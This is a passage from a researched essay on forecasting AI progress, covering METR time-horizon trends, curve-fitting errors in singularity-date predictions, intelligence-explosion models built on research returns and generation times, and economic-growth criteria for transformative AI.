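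Linear growth on the index and exponential growth in the horizon can describe the same progress. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. By that rule, fourteen points a year correspond to 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days.

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale can show which description of AI progress is right, because one more unit isn't guaranteed to mean the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Changing the scale can even produce an infinity, as in Ord's example of the time between failures. Anyone who derives a finite date from AI data therefore has to justify the choice of scale as well as the curve.

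The best evidence of a recent change in the pace of AI progress comes from METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's data. METR reported on 5 November 2026 that the scores of Anthropic's systems on the company's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8.

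The result depends partly on systems that the public cannot use. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that progress in the public systems alone could be read as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate, but he thinks the internal systems rule this out. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a line that becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. Even the steeper line would never reach infinity, so a forecaster who wants a date for that has to show that the slope will keep rising, which requires a theory of why it rose.

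### Two attempts to fit a finite date

In August 2025, soon after METR had measured GPT-5, a post on the online forum LessWrong reported that METR's horizons followed a hyperbola. Its curve was:

H = C/(T − t)^q

H is the horizon, which becomes infinite at T. C sets the scale, and q sets the shape. Each value of q gave a different date.

| q | Date on which the horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|
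| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The fit improved as q rose, up to 40, so the data alone favoured later dates. The author limited q to 3 by assuming that an infinite horizon would follow a one-month horizon within a few months. That assumption, more than the data, produced a latest date in November 2026, two days after the doomsday date in the 1960 population equation.

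The post's main evidence was that the hyperbola fit the data much more closely than an exponential did. Another forum member checked the code and found that the author had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both curves' errors against the horizons.

The scale matters because the horizons range from seconds to hours. A curve that gives twice the true value is off by 2 minutes for a 2-minute horizon and by 120 minutes for a 2-hour horizon. When the errors are squared, the second counts 3,600 times as much as the first, but on a logarithmic scale they count equally. A curve fitted to logarithms therefore gives up accuracy on long horizons, where the comparison was strictest.

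When the forum member fitted both curves to the horizons themselves, the exponential's total squared error fell from 1.29 to 0.11, while the hyperbola with a q of 2 stayed at 0.21. When he fitted both to logarithms, the hyperbola again did worse. The post's author accepted the correction. METR had also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than either a hyperbola or a straight line.

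The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola but did not show that growth will stay exponential. The same forum member found that a double exponential was almost indistinguishable from the exponential on the existing data, although it predicts far faster growth later. An S-curve with more adjustable parameters fitted even more closely and predicts slower growth. The hyperbola's dates for q = 1, 2 and 3 have all passed without an infinite horizon.

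Cam Pedersen's attempt in February 2026 was partly a joke, with a countdown to the millisecond, but he was open about his method. Pedersen, in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, fitted a hyperbola to each of five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI systems;
- the amount of text that a dollar buys from an AI system;
- the intervals between major releases;
- the share of code written by the programming assistant Copilot;
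- the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

For each series, Pedersen tried many singularity dates and looked for one that fitted better than those on either side. In four series he found none. The fit kept improving as he moved the date later, because a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the distant future is nearly a straight line over a few years, so the best-fitting date was just the latest one he tried. Only the count of papers had a best date within the range, a Tuesday in 2034. When a reader found errors in three of the MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date stayed the same, because those scores had not influenced it.

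He concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. His data cannot support the claim about machines. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code cannot exceed 100 per cent, so neither could follow a hyperbola to infinity, and the Copilot series had only two points. He also took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys before fitting, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

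The date of 2034 has a different weakness. Pedersen compared hyperbolas only with one another and with a straight line, and in that comparison any curve that bends upwards will appear to reach infinity at a finite date. A count of papers that grew by a steady 25 per cent a year would produce a date roughly nine years after the middle of the series, although such growth never becomes infinite. To rule this out, he would have had to test an exponential as well. He recognised that the number of papers cannot become infinite, and he treats the date as the point by which the trend must break.

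### From a time horizon to an automated coder

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's data to estimate when AI will cross a threshold. The group has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as quoted in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*. The group's forecasts became widely known through *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over programming at a leading AI company in early 2027, though none of its authors considered 2027 the median year.

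The simpler of the two models behind the scenario worked in five steps:

1. Start from the horizon at 80 per cent success, which was 15 minutes in early 2025.
2. Assume an initial doubling time, with a central estimate of 4.5 months.
3. Assume either that the doubling time stays constant or that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. Each option received about 40 per cent of the probability.
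4. Choose the horizon at which AI could do all of an AI company's programming. Nikola Jurkovic chose one and a half months and Eli Lifland ten years.
5. Shorten the result to allow for AI's growing help with research, and add a few months for the system to become cheap enough.

Repeating this many times with randomly varied inputs produced a range of dates. The table shows the central case before step 5.

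| Doubling time | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon | Infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 45 months | 73 months | Never |
| 10 per cent shorter each time | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds differ by a factor of 80. With a constant doubling time, this puts their dates more than two years apart. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the gap is only eight months, because the curve is by then close to the point where it becomes infinite.

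A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published a long critique of the model in June 2025. He objected mainly to its assumption that each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the last. Under that assumption, the date the curve becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, so the starting horizon hardly matters. When another reader lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most common result was still an automated programmer in mid-2026. The physicist found little justification for the 10 per cent rate of shrinkage, which the model treated as certain. He also fitted two curves to METR's data almost equally well, and one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

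His other main objection was to step 5. Applied to past years, the model's formula for AI's help with research implied that progress was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, but Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools had sped up part of that work by only 3 to 30 per cent.

The forecasters preferred their second model, which used the horizon only up to tasks that take about a month. It then added about two years, by their central estimates, for remaining obstacles such as handling larger codebases. This makes the result less sensitive to the curve, but the physicist noted that the extra times are guesses about systems that don't yet exist.

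Kokotajlo and Lifland paid him a $500 reward for the errors he had found and promised corrections, which they thought might move their median substantially. They did not accept that his objections overturned their main claim, that AI could plausibly automate programming by 2027, and they challenged critics to produce a better forecast. Their reply is fair with respect to decisions, because people who must plan for AI need some estimate. But it does not answer the objection to the curve, because even the best available forecast can take its date mostly from an untested assumption.

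Lifland had already revised the model to treat the rate of shrinkage as uncertain, as part of a change that moved his median to 2030. By April 2026 the project's two main forecasters were giving medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", a system able to do all the programming at a leading AI company. Both had the same measurements from METR, so the two-year difference comes from their judgement.

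AI progress has been closer to the scenario than its early critics expected. GPT-5's horizon at 80 per cent success was only 25 minutes in August 2025. A reader commenting on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against *AI 2027*, whose chart showed four hours by the end of that year. According to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026, so the chart's date was only a few months too early. This gives little support to the model, however, because Lifland had confirmed to the physicist that the chart's curve was a rough illustration and did not come from the model.

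Later criticism has focused on how well METR's horizon reflects real work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar because unreliability is AI's main weakness. The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter but has grown at a similar rate, so using it mainly delays the date when AI reaches a given threshold. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six AI systems tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index.

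Naam has estimated the gap from records that OpenAI and Google published of how often AI completes their researchers' tasks. He calculates horizons at 80 per cent success of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for faulty tasks and tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from the Epoch index give horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter, it would be five doublings behind, and a date based on METR's tasks would be about 20 months too early. Naam thinks the delay is longer, because the horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than these forecasts imply.

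Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR's times are those of a capable newcomer to a project, and an expert who knows the work may need only a tenth as long. Researchers may also give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate even as its ability rises. But these explanations don't make the benchmark a better guide to the date, because an automated coder has to do the company's actual work, and forecasters still know little about how quickly the time horizon for that work is growing.

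### When an S-curve will bend

All these forecasts assume that the trend will last until it reaches the threshold. Critics often reply, as they did to Kurzweil, that every exponential eventually becomes an S-curve. Scott Alexander accepts this in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but argues that it doesn't help predict when the bend will come. He gives three examples of people who expected it too early. United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to level off, and energy forecasters did the same for the growth of solar power. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons, but the next AI system soon contradicted it.

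Alexander thinks the best way to predict a bend is to understand what drives the trend. An engineer could have worked out roughly how fast each type of aircraft engine could go, and so where its speed records would stop. For a trend that nobody understands, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. In the version he uses, the chance that a trend of age A continues for at least another t years is:

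A/(A + t)

He dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it about seven years old. It then has an even chance of lasting another seven years and a 22 per cent chance of ending within two.

The result depends on what counts as the trend. If METR's faster doublings began in early 2024, they have lasted nearly three years, and the same formula gives them a 40 per cent chance of ending within two more. Progress could continue for decades at the older, slower rate, but the forecast dates in the late 2020s mostly depend on the faster one.

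Alexander also chose cases in which forecasters expected a trend to bend too soon, but the opposite mistake is just as easy to find. By 1960, world population had been growing hyperbolically for about 260 years, if that phase began in 1700, as Yakovenko suggests. Lindy's law would have given this growth less than a 4 per cent chance of ending within ten years, yet the growth rate peaked about three years later. Anyone watching birth rates in the richer countries had better reason to expect a slowdown than Lindy's law provided.

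Alexander therefore asks people who predict a plateau in AI to explain what will cause it. Forecasters who predict an automated coder in 2028 should likewise explain what will keep the horizon doubling until then. For the next few years, they can point to planned data centres and known training methods. Beyond that, their forecasts increasingly depend on AI speeding up its own development.

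## The time from automated AI research to runaway progress

The AI Futures forecasts stop at the automated coder. Models of an intelligence explosion start slightly later, when AI does all the research as well as the programming, and calculate how quickly progress would accelerate from there. They estimate a length of time, such as a year and a half, but not the date it would start.

### From Solomonoff's halving times to the returns ratio

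Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a model of this kind in 1985, which Ord summarises in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on them takes over the work of making them faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4 years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite.

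Solomonoff's four years assume that every doubling requires the same amount of work. In practice, chipmakers have needed ever more researchers and capital to keep up the pace. Recent models allow for this with Charles Jones's equation for ideas that get harder to find:

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the quality of AI software, usually measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given level of ability, and E is research labour. The proportional growth rate of A is E^λ/A^β. Doubling the labour multiplies this rate by 2^λ, and doubling A divides it by 2^β because the easier improvements have already been made.

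As long as people do the research, labour grows only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same computers run more researchers, or cleverer ones. The models therefore assume that labour is proportional to A. Writing E = kA and c = k^λ gives:

dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = cA^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ through extra labour and divides it by 2^β through harder problems. The returns ratio, r = λ/β, shows which effect is stronger. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If r is 1, growth stays exponential. If r is above 1, the feedback exponent 1 + λ − β is also above 1, so growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at a finite date.

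### A tenfold speed-up in a year and a half

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper focuses on an explosion driven by software alone, because a company can put a better AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years.

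They take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made them in 2025 from the history of three subfields of AI research. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting the people who published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged across the subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39.

With these values, the growth rate rises by 31 per cent with each doubling of A, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

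Chan and colleagues stop the calculation there. If the equation kept holding, infinitely many more doublings would occur in less than two more months. The table below repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Time until A is infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
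| 0.9 | 107% | Never | Never |
| 1.05 | 97% | 9.8 years | 10.9 years |
| 1.2 | 87% | 31 months | 34 months |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.9 | 53% | 9 months | 10 months |

The evidence does not narrow r down to any one of these rows. Ho and Whitfill's 90 per cent intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals include values at which progress would not accelerate.

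The time also depends on λ and β separately. A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. This is surprising because people working on the same problems at the same time tend to duplicate each other's efforts, which is why Jones's model, as Ord presents it, keeps λ at or below 1. If λ is 1 and r is still 1.39, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months.

The starting pace is another weak point. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10^13 tokens (small pieces of text) a day. An AI system uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day, so OpenAI's computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way would give a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that AI with expert ability would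 cost no more to run than today's systems.

If so many AI researchers replaced a few thousand people, progress might jump before any feedback began. The 17-month estimate omits this jump, which would make it too long. But today's pace also comes partly from rapid growth in computing power, and the model holds computing power constant, which makes the estimate too short. Nobody has measured either error well.

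### What could slow the feedback

Chan and colleagues list four frictions: diminishing returns, limited computing power and data, tasks that AI cannot do, and steps that take a long time regardless of the researcher's ability. The estimates of r account only for diminishing returns, and even as a measure of those they may be too high. Some software improvements work best at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps large training runs far more than small ones, so part of the progress attributed to software may have required bigger computers. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of computers.

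Other omissions suggest a higher r. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. A more capable AI system might also have ideas that no number of less capable systems would produce. Jones's equation itself may not apply when efficiency doubles every few weeks, because economists have mostly tested it on industries that grow by a few per cent a year.

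The evidence on computing power is divided. Researchers test ideas by running experiments, and Whitfill and Cheryl Wu found in 2025 that a software explosion is impossible if those experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not help, since they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. The limit disappears if researchers can reliably predict from small experiments what will work at large scale. They already make some such predictions, but the available data are not enough to determine how far they can take the method.

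A shortage of data may limit progress more in some fields than in others. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by letting AI systems learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research has the same advantage, since an AI system can test whether a change makes training faster. Biology often requires slow and expensive experiments.

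In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show how a task that AI cannot do might stop the acceleration. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, the total would fall by only half. Progress would be fast for a while and then stall, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

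The main counterargument is theoretical. Davidson and three co-authors found in 2026 that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could produce an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But there are no data on which research tasks will take longest to automate, or how much they would slow the rest.

Training takes time, currently three months or more for some of the largest models. Companies can avoid part of the wait by repeatedly improving an existing model, and more efficient training would shorten it. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how far either approach can go. This friction matters most for dating because it determines whether the equation can have a finite date at all.

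### Why a finite date requires ever shorter generations

In the equation dA/dt = cA^(1+λ−β), growth is either no faster than exponential or fast enough to become infinite at a finite date. Ord showed that this sharp division comes from the choice of equation. He gives the example:

dA/dt = A log A

The solution is a double exponential, so it does not reach infinity at any finite date. Such growth could occur if each researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. The exception is narrow, since growth at a rate of A(log A)² does reach infinity at a finite date.

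Ord's second result applies much more widely. All these equations assume that each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, developers have to finish an improved AI system before it can help with its successor. If the time per generation has a minimum, however short, only a finite number of generations fit into any period. Each generation adds a finite amount, so A is finite at every date no matter how large the gains are.

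A finite date therefore requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. In the table below, the first generation takes 12 months and n is the generation number.

| Generation times in months | Time for 10 generations | Time for 1,000 generations | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 12, 12, 12, … | 10 years | 1,000 years | Infinite |
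| 12/n: 12, 6, 4, 3, … | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | Infinite |
| 12/n²: 12, 3, 1.3, 0.75, … | 18.6 months | 19.7 months | 19.7 months |

Whether A becomes infinite depends on how quickly generation times shrink, and hardly at all on the size of the gains. If the nth generation takes 12/n² months, A becomes infinite after 19.7 months even if every generation adds the same fixed amount. If it takes 12/n months, A never becomes infinite, even if each generation multiplies it by an enormous and rising factor. Hans Moravec had found the same boundary in his version of Solomonoff's model, in which computing speed need not double with each generation. Speed can rise with the square of the generation number, but rising in proportion to that number is not enough.

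Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops take seconds, such as an AI system rewriting the software tools that surround it. But those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would soon run out unless the underlying model changed too. Other loops, such as developing a successor to today's chip-making machines, take decades.

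He therefore considers a sequence of phases more plausible than a singularity. Growth is exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers. It accelerates as AI shortens each generation, becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate, when generation times reach their minimum, and then levels off at some ceiling. A hyperbola could fit the accelerating phase well, but the date on which the curve becomes infinite would lie outside that phase.

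A minimum generation time also makes the 17-month calculation more demanding. Only five successive three-month training runs fit in 17 months. If improvements arrived only with newly trained models, each run would have to make AI software about three times as efficient to achieve the required doublings.

Progress can still be fast without becoming infinite. If every generation doubled A and took one month, A would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would deliver a decade of progress every year. Chan and colleagues would count that as an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, so under their definition a minimum generation time rules out an explosion.

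### A range of dates from the same equation

The equation for automated research gives a single date for any set of values, as though progress were perfectly smooth. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, replaced smooth growth with separate ideas that arrive at random. Each idea raises capability by a fixed percentage, and ideas arrive faster as capability grows. They used the average values from Chan and colleagues, with which the smooth equation becomes infinite after 16.7 months. (The 19 months calculated earlier is longer because that method speeds up growth only at the end of each doubling.)

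| Gain in capability from each idea | Average time until infinite | 5–95% range | Chance that it takes a year or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5–17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4–21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7–31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9–57.0 months | 20% |

Good and bad luck nearly cancel out when progress consists of many small ideas, but if it consists of a few large ones, a single slow discovery can delay everything that follows. In this model, randomness changes only the timing, and A still becomes infinite if and only if r is above 1.

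The forecast's relative uncertainty stays the same as the date approaches. If each idea doubles capability, the remaining time has a 90 per cent chance of being between 2.1 and 7.1 times the current average doubling time. With a doubling time of 4.5 months, that range is 9.7 to 31.9 months. When the doubling time has fallen to one month, the range is 2.1 to 7.1 months, so the upper end is still more than three times the lower end.

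All of this assumes that r is known, but uncertainty about r is the larger problem. Li and colleagues tried a distribution for r that matches Ho and Whitfill's interval of 0.73 to 2.09. It implies a 74 per cent chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance of more than five years and a 7 per cent chance of more than ten. The average time is infinite because values of r just above 1 produce extremely long times.

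Li and colleagues also studied a fixed delay between finding an improvement and using it in research. Any such delay removes the finite date, whatever the value of r, which agrees with Ord's result, but growth still accelerates. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. A's growth rate then doubles about as often, rising tenfold roughly every 21 months.

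The result also depends on how companies use their AI researchers. If companies permanently assigned half of these researchers to safety or other work, the result would rise from 16.7 months to about 44. If the share assigned elsewhere kept rising, reaching 47 per cent at ten times today's capability and 85 per cent at a thousand times, growth would become merely exponential.

Li and colleagues stress that their numbers illustrate the mathematics and are not forecasts of AI development. Nobody knows how much a typical idea contributes, and the model leaves out limits on computing power and data. The model is mainly useful for showing that a date quoted to the month, such as 16.7 months after full automation, would be far too precise even if the equation were right.

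### Recognising the start

Li and colleagues also used the model to calculate how soon an ideal observer could detect the acceleration. This observer sees every idea, knows the initial rate, and must decide whether ideas are arriving at a steady or accelerating rate, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Late detection is a danger mainly when progress comes in large steps. If each idea raises capability by 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take 6.6 months on average and leave about ten months before the singularity. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas, but they take 17.3 months and leave only 1.7 months.

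Real observers have a harder task, because they see papers and product releases instead of ideas. For example, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal AI system in October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. The number of manuscripts is a poor measure of the number of ideas if some manuscripts are wrong and others add little.

Rising growth rates also do not prove that a singularity is coming. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would follow a curve of the form e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite. He suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, since these are better evidence of whether the acceleration can continue.

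Chan and colleagues propose that companies also report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how quickly their algorithms are becoming more efficient. They concede that nobody has yet precisely defined the start of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's criterion is a sustained twofold acceleration of AI progress. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic, with a confidence interval that includes values above and below this threshold.

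Acceleration is self-sustaining only if the pace of research keeps rising without further growth in staff or computing power. Even a clear doubling of the pace would not show this, because a company could double its pace once by giving its engineers good coding agents or buying more computers, and then continue at the new speed.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress meets that condition. Improvement must pass through three links. More research effort improves the software, better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to the research effort. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another changes by 1 per cent. Progress can accelerate by itself if the product of all three is above 1:

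return to research × effect of better software on capability × effect of capability on research effort > 1

They set the first at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the second at 6.5, on a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the index must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents.

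On these figures, the feedback has about 60 per cent of the required strength. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, a gain of 15 per cent per point would raise research productivity sevenfold every year. At 9 per cent per point, it rises a little more than threefold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but that the feedback seems to be getting stronger. Their conclusion depends on the inputs. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one estimate they cite suggests, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent per point, which the estimated 9 per cent already exceeds. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests that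 effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.

The laboratories' own figures show that they are automating their research quickly:

- Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025.
- It also reports that AI completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. Anthropic used its own AI models to make these ratings.
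- OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every human working day in mid-August 2026.

These figures measure code, tasks and hours, not research progress. For example, if a researcher starts ten agents and discards nine of the results, the total includes the hours of all ten agents, even though only one produced a useful result. Li and colleagues note that OpenAI's data do not provide an estimate of effective research labour or of r.

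Reported productivity gains are closer to the inputs the models use, but they vary widely. Technical workers in a METR survey said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported roughly 4 times for its own staff. Both figures are based on people's impressions, and the surveys covered different workers and AI systems. Some work also still requires human researchers. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

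Outsiders do not know how much the laboratories spend on running AI researchers compared with human staff and experiments, so they cannot tell how much research effort is growing. If companies published this figure, economists could test the 15 per cent threshold with much better data.

A strong feedback loop might still accelerate only some of AI's abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that make AI useful elsewhere. A computer can quickly check whether an algorithm runs faster, so AI could improve rapidly at that work while its judgement on tasks that are harder to check improved at an ordinary pace. The efficiency measure A would then accelerate as predicted without AI becoming broadly superhuman.

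### From a length of time to a calendar date

To turn 17 months into a calendar date, a forecaster also needs to predict when AI will fully automate AI research. Chan and colleagues write that tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, and that full automation within a few years deserves serious consideration. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set itself a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. According to The Decoder, Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and one of Chan's co-authors, estimated in May 2026 that the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement was about 30 per cent by 2027 and roughly 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

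If OpenAI meets its target and this amounts to full automation, progress would be ten times as fast by August 2029, using the central r of 1.39. It would reach that speed in October 2030 with an r of 1.2, in December 2028 with an r of 1.9, and never with an r below 1. If full automation came at the end of 2028 instead, progress would be ten times as fast by the end of May 2030, again with an r of 1.39.

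OpenAI's target is a weak starting point for such a calculation. It is a company's goal, and an AI system could qualify as an "automated researcher" while people still chose its projects and checked its results. Clark's event is closer to the models' assumptions, but his probabilities are a personal judgement and imply a 40 per cent chance that the event comes after 2028 or never.

The choice of starting date also affects the calculation. All the times in the model are proportional to the length of the first doubling, which is 4.5 months at today's pace. If partial automation had already shortened it to three months when AI took over completely, the tenfold speed-up would take a little over 11 months instead of 17. The resulting pace would be ten times the faster starting pace, or fifteen times today's.

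## Forecasts of economic transformation from AI

Even a fifteenfold speed-up in AI research would only make software improve faster. Farms, factories and hospitals might not produce noticeably more until years later. Forecasters who want to know when AI will transform the economy therefore look for a sharp change in output. Most use a growth rate as their criterion and avoid the word "singularity".

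### Criteria based on output

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition depends on the AI's effects rather than how it works, so a collection of specialised systems could meet it, but a machine with every human ability would not if nobody used it. The definition has no numerical threshold, which makes such a transition hard to date. People who lived through the industrial revolution would have struggled to name the year it happened. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the same organisation, made the definition measurable in a 2020 report by requiring that the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now.

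Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, used the same factor of ten. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, so he set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30 per cent a year. The criterion has to cover the whole world because single countries sometimes exceed that rate for ordinary reasons. Guyana's economy, for example, grew by more than 60 per cent in 2022 as its new oil fields expanded production.

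At a constant growth rate g, output doubles every ln 2/ln(1 + g) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 years | 1.3-fold | Average since 1900 |
| 18.9% | 4 years | 5.7-fold | Christiano's slower doubling |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2-fold | Nordhaus's threshold |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14-fold | Davidson's threshold |
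| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold | Christiano's faster doubling |

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed as a test whether world output will double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. He expected that it would and called this a slow takeoff, although the economy would by then be growing six times as fast as today.

A smooth hyperbola passes the test for a slow takeoff. On the simplest one, each doubling takes half of the time left until the curve becomes infinite. A four-year doubling runs from eight years before that date to four years before it, and the first one-year doubling starts two years before it. Governments would have two years between the two doublings. On Roodman's curve for world output, they would have more than five. If growth jumped straight from 3 per cent to 100, there would be no four-year doubling to serve as a warning.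 The test doesn't specify a date, so a forecaster could be sure of a slow takeoff without knowing when it would happen.

### Forecasts made before 2025

Cotra estimated how much computation developers would need to train a transformative system and when they could afford it. She based the first estimate partly on comparisons with the human brain. In 2020 her median forecast was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

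Epoch AI later built a similar model called the Direct Approach. It estimated the required computation from scaling laws, which describe the regular improvement in AI systems trained with more computing power. With Epoch's default inputs, the model gave a median of 2036 and a 70 per cent chance by 2050, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Those inputs extrapolated past trends and did not represent Epoch staff's considered opinion.

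Cotra and Epoch both defined transformative AI by its economic effects, but their models calculate when developers could train a system capable of having those effects. The models do not estimate how long the economy would then take to respond.

Forecasters who relied on judgement gave later dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies predictions, ran a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. The "superforecasters" among them, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 20.5 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists.

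In a 2021 report published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson examined whether explosive growth could occur by 2100 but did not predict a date. He concluded that economics provides no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu later put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50 per cent if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour.

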